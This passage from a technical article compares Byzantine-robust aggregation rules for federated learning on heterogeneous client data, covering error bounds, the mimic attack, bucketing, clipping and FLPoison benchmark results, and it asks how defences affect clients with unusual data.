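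The random vote adds noise even when clients agree. If all three gradients are 1 and B is 3, it is right only 74% of the time, whereas the ordinary vote is always right. One extreme client makes the noise much worse. If its entry is −30, B must be at least 30, and a client with a gradient of 1 then sends a plus sign with a probability of only 52%. The server also has to choose B without seeing the gradients. If clients reported their largest entries to help it choose, a malicious client could report a huge one and make the honest votes almost random.

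Because of this noise, the method is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of a local optimum, though the neighbourhood shrinks as the number of clients grows. An earlier fix added noise to each gradient before taking its sign, but that noise had to grow without limit over training. In one version of the newer method, the randomness also protects privacy by hiding whether any single example was in a client's data.

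Heterogeneity also reduces the number of attackers the random vote can tolerate. Attackers who know the average honest gradient can all send the wrong sign, and each cancels one expected vote. Their number must therefore stay below the absolute value of the sum of the honest gradients, divided by B. For the three clients this limit is 1/3, so the vote cannot tolerate even one attacker. For the 99 clients it is 11, so the vote can tolerate ten attackers, or 9% of all clients. If every honest client had the same gradient and B equaled its size, the limit would be the number of honest clients.

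### What a perfect filter leaves behind

Filters lose unusual clients in a different way. A lemma in the SignGuard paper by Xu and colleagues limits the damage from removing a share β of the n clients:

expected squared error ≤ β²κ² / (1 − β)² + σ² / ((1 − β)n)

The error is the distance between the average of the remaining clients' gradients and the true gradient over all clients' data. κ is the largest distance between one client's true gradient and that overall gradient, and σ² is the batch noise.

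The first term follows because the deviations of all clients from the overall gradient add up to zero. The deviations of the removed clients add up to a vector of length at most βnκ, so those of the remaining clients add up to a vector of the same length in the opposite direction. Dividing by the number of remaining clients, (1 − β)n, gives at most βκ/(1 − β).

The first term is 0.012κ² when the server removes 10% of the clients (β = 0.1), 0.0625κ² when it removes 20%, and 0.44κ² when it removes 40%. Larger batches reduce the noise term but not this one. In the example with three clients, a filter that rejected the third would get an average of 1 instead of −1/3, an error of 4/3. This is exactly the error the lemma allows for β = 1/3 and κ = 8/3.

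The error reaches the limit only if the removed clients all deviate in the same direction, as hospitals from one region might. If the filter removed ten of 50 clients and they deviated in unrelated directions, the squared error would be a tenth as large.

As in Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem, an error remains even if the filter removes exactly the attackers, because the target includes the attackers' data. An operator who wants a model only for the honest clients would consider that filter perfect. The lemma also applies to any other group of removed clients, including honest ones. SignGuard-Sim rejected about nine of 40 honest clients even with evenly distributed data. If a filter always rejected the same nine with unevenly distributed data, it could leave a squared error of 0.084κ².

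### Why a better filter cannot remove the problem

Some of this error is unavoidable when the server sees only the updates. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 for a parameter and two send 5. The correct average is 1 if those two are honest clients with unusual data, and 0 if they are attackers. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is off by 0.5 or more in at least one of them. More training rounds and larger batches do not help the server tell the two cases apart.

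The same argument works for any share β of unusual clients. If they lie at a distance D from the others, the two correct averages differ by βD, and the server's error is at least βD/2 in one of the cases. The unusual clients are (1 − β)D from the overall average, which is κ. The squared error can therefore be as large as

β²κ² / (4(1 − β)²)

under any rule. This is a quarter of the first term in Xu and colleagues' lemma, so even the best possible rule could guarantee an error only half as large as the lemma's.

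*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) bases a proof on the fact that attackers who follow the protocol but choose their own inputs look exactly like honest clients. The paper also shows that, as long as most clients are honest, a server can find a vector within about 2.4r of the honest average, where r is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all honest updates. But a single honest client with very unusual data can make this ball much larger, which weakens the guarantee.

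Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, do not try to remove malicious clients, because removal may reduce accuracy when data are heterogeneous and nobody attacks. They judge a rule by comparing its error with the uncertainty in the round. If two of the ten clients in the example may be malicious, the averages of all possible groups of eight range from 0 to 1.25, so even the midpoint may be off by 0.625. An error of that size should not count against a rule. However, they found that rules that approximate the average well by this measure did not perform well in experiments, because attackers sent outliers.

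A server can avoid the ambiguity only with other information, such as the trusted data in FLTrust or a few clients it knows to be honest.

### Copying an honest client, and mixing updates before filtering

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi published in 2022, malicious clients exploit this ambiguity by copying an honest client. In the example with gradients 1, 1 and −3, one attacker who copies the first client brings the average to zero, so the parameter stops moving. If a second attacker does the same, the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

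If attackers add ten copies of one client's update to the updates from 40 honest clients, that client's weight in a plain average rises from 2.5% to 22%. The average moves a fifth of the way towards the copied update, which gives a squared error of up to 0.04κ². The attack does most harm when the copied client has very unusual data. If all clients have identical data, the copies only give more weight to that client's batch noise.

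Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than individual updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard a minority's contribution.

Suppose six honest clients have gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3. Their mean is −1/3, but their median is 1, which has the wrong sign. Averaging the gradients in random buckets of two and then taking the median of those averages gives the right sign with probability 4/5. This is the probability that the two −3s land in different buckets. The averages are then −1, −1 and 1, and their median is −1. If the two −3s share a bucket, the averages are 1, 1 and −3, and the median is 1 again.

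Bucketing weakens protection because one attacker spoils its whole bucket. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that with buckets of two, a rule that could tolerate up to half of the clients being malicious may fail when a quarter are. In the worst case, every attacker is in a different bucket, so a quarter of the clients can spoil half of the buckets.

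### Shortening deviations or ignoring them

Centred clipping limits each client's influence but excludes no one, whether an honest client with unusual data or an attacker. The server starts from an estimate of the average update and shortens each update's deviation from it to a maximum length τ. It then averages the clipped updates to get a new estimate and may repeat the process.

Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to aggregation with the Huber loss and calculate its error. If a share β of clients are attackers who all deviate far in the same direction, the squared error is β/(1 − 2β) times the honest updates' mean squared deviation from their average, so it is zero if honest clients all send the same update. This formula holds for the clipping radius their theory prescribes, and only if no honest client deviates too far. For β = 0.2, the factor is one third. The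 earlier argument about indistinguishable clients gives a minimum factor of 0.0625, so centred clipping's error can be more than five times the unavoidable error.

The researchers' own rule, truncated-quadratic aggregation, ignores every update beyond a set radius. In a demonstration with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine malicious ones around (10, 10), centred clipping settled away from the honest average even when it started at that average. The truncated rule moved towards the honest average from both starting points the researchers tried.

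None of the honest points in that demonstration was unusual. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the estimate is already at the honest average, the prescribed radius is twice the root-mean-square deviation of honest updates. One unusual client among 40 otherwise identical honest ones deviates by about six times the root-mean-square value, or three times the radius. The truncated rule would ignore its update, and centred clipping would shorten its deviation to about a third. But an attacker just inside the radius would keep full influence under both rules.

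### Seventeen defences on even and uneven data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built the FLPoison benchmark to compare defences under the same conditions. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one version of training, clients sent a single gradient per round, and in the other they trained locally for five steps or passes before sending an update. For the uneven data, the researchers drew class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, as in the main tests of the invariant aggregator and AlignIns. All clients took part in every round.

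When nobody attacked and clients sent single gradients, the average accuracy across all rules on CIFAR-10 was 74.7% with even data and 63.0% with uneven data. On MNIST, it was 96.9% and 93.7%. These figures include plain averaging and do not show how much each defence reduces accuracy.

Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack, but only for data split evenly. Compared with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for every parameter, lost two percentage points on MNIST, five on AG-News, nine on Fashion-MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. SignGuard, a filter that keeps most clients, lost at most 0.13 points on any of them.

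The next table gives accuracies in percent from the FLPoison benchmark for untargeted attacks. Each figure averages eight attacks and, judging by the benchmark's other averages, one run without an attack. The benchmark does not include a majority vote, and SignGuard is its only sign-based rule. FLAME and FLTrust use angles.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, one gradient, even | CIFAR-10, one gradient, uneven | CIFAR-10, local training, even | CIFAR-10, local training, uneven | MNIST, one gradient, even | MNIST, one gradient, uneven |
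|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.4 | 51.1 | 63.5 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Norm clipping | 65.8 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 82.6 | 61.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| Krum | 65.8 | 43.9 | 73.7 | 57.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Krum with bucketing | 41.1 | 24.2 | 54.3 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 26.4 |
| SignGuard | 71.8 | 44.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 54.7 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 94.4 | 55.0 |
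| FLTrust | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 95.4 | 88.3 |

With single gradients on CIFAR-10, uneven data lowered accuracy by 27 points for SignGuard and 23 for FLAME, but by only six for plain averaging. On uneven data, plain averaging was therefore more accurate than SignGuard and about as accurate as FLAME. Norm clipping, which uses neither signs nor angles, was 19 points more accurate than SignGuard.

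When clients trained for several local steps before sending updates, SignGuard lost less than one point of accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data and was 16 points more accurate than plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra steps even out small deviations and make malicious ones stand out. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, most clients also share several classes, so their updates have much in common once batch noise averages out. The result may not hold for clients that share few classes.

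FLTrust lost at most about seven points in any of these comparisons and was the only rule in the table that stayed above 62% on uneven MNIST data. In the benchmark, however, the server had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data, and FLTrust can fail when the trusted data are unrepresentative.

Bucketing made Krum less accurate in every column, including the uneven settings it was designed for. According to the benchmark, the method needs 2f + 2 < n/s, where f is the number of attackers, n the number of clients and s the bucket size. With 50 clients and buckets of two, it tolerates at most 11 attackers. The poor results are therefore probably due to its lower tolerance for attackers rather than a failure to help unusual clients.

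Uneven data also help attackers who hide among honest updates. On MNIST with single gradients, average accuracy across all aggregation rules under the Min-Max attack fell from 87.2% on even data to 27.6% on uneven data. Under the Little Is Enough attack, it fell from 88.7% to 31.6%. Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only three points.

The mimic attack, by contrast, lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 with single gradients by 7.2 points on even data and 6.5 points on uneven data. The drop was no larger on uneven data, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to heterogeneity. The attack multiplies the batch noise of the client it copies, and that noise may explain more of the drop.

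### Accuracy when attackers leave the main task alone

Untargeted attacks make it hard to tell how much accuracy is lost to the defence itself and how much to the attack. The benchmark's results for backdoors and false labels separate the two better, because most of these attackers try to preserve ordinary accuracy. The table shows results for single gradients, averaged over seven attacks. Attack success is the percentage of targeted inputs that the model classified as the attackers wanted.

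| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, even, accuracy | CIFAR-10, uneven, accuracy | CIFAR-10, uneven, attack success | MNIST, uneven, accuracy | MNIST, uneven, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65.9 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 94.7 | 62.5 |
| Norm clipping | 71.0 | 74.7 | 52.6 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75.1 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 74.9 | 39.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.7 | 52.0 | 8.8 | 81.6 | 44.4 |
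| SignGuard | 73.7 | 50.5 | 42.6 | 93.3 | 54.9 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.6 | 17.7 | 88.5 | 30.3 |
| FLTrust | 75.2 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 89.5 | 20.4 |

When CIFAR-10 data was split evenly across clients, SignGuard and FLAME were slightly more accurate than norm clipping. When the data was split unevenly, SignGuard was 24 points less accurate than norm clipping and FLAME was 23 points less accurate, probably because both rules rejected honest clients. Large malicious updates cannot explain the gap, since both rules also clip norms.

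FLAME and Multi-Krum lost accuracy but protected much better than norm clipping. The attacks worked on 52.6% of targeted inputs under norm clipping, 17.7% under FLAME and 8.8% under Multi-Krum. SignGuard lost as much accuracy, but the attacks still worked 42.6% of the time. On uneven MNIST data, the median was 20 points less accurate than plain averaging, although the two were equally accurate on even data.

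Tuning may account for part of these differences. Zhang and colleagues used lower learning rates for some defences on uneven data because strict filtering slowed training. The lower rates could also explain why norm clipping did better on uneven than on even CIFAR-10 data. With local training, SignGuard reached 75.6% accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data, compared with 70.1% for norm clipping and 69.5% for plain averaging, so its large loss occurs only when clients send single gradients.

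### Which clients and classes lose accuracy

A filter that rejects only a few clients can remove most examples of a class if those clients hold them. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that defences make this worse by weighting all remaining clients equally, which does not correct the imbalance in their labels.

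FedLAW learns the clients' weights during training by looking for the model and weights that together minimise the weighted sum of the clients' errors. An upper limit on each weight stops one client from dominating, and a limit on the number of clients with a positive weight lets the server exclude suspected attackers. Each training round requires two exchanges of messages, because clients must also report their errors and gradients for a trial model.

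In an experiment on MNIST with ten clients, four of whom sent reversed gradients, the honest clients' weights stabilised and the attackers' weights stayed low. But the objective can always be lowered by shifting weight from clients with large errors to clients with small ones, and a client with unusual data tends to have a large error. In the example with best values −1, −1 and 3, the averaged model gives the third client four times the error of the others, so minimising over the weights would reduce that client's influence. FedLAW's weight updates also favour typical clients, because they give more weight to clients whose gradients agree with the current weighted average. An attacker can also falsely report a low error.

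The benchmark's accuracies cover the whole test set, so they do not show which clients or classes lose accuracy. A small overall loss can hide a complete failure for a few of them. If a model with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped recognising one of the ten classes, its overall accuracy would fall by about nine points. On a handwriting test with 62 equally common characters, the same failure would lower accuracy by only 1.5 points. If a hospital's patients made up 2% of the test set and accuracy for them fell from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points, less than many papers treat as negligible.

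Scores that count every class equally make poor performance on rare classes easier to see. The F1 scores in the FedSECA experiments appear to count classes this way, because a model that always predicts the same class scores so low. FedSECA's large drop in F1 on skin lesions therefore suggests that it did badly on some of the rarer lesion types, but a single average does not identify which. To find out whether a defence harms a particular hospital, the federation would have to test the model separately on that hospital's patients, with and without the defence, and record how often the server rejects the hospital's updates.
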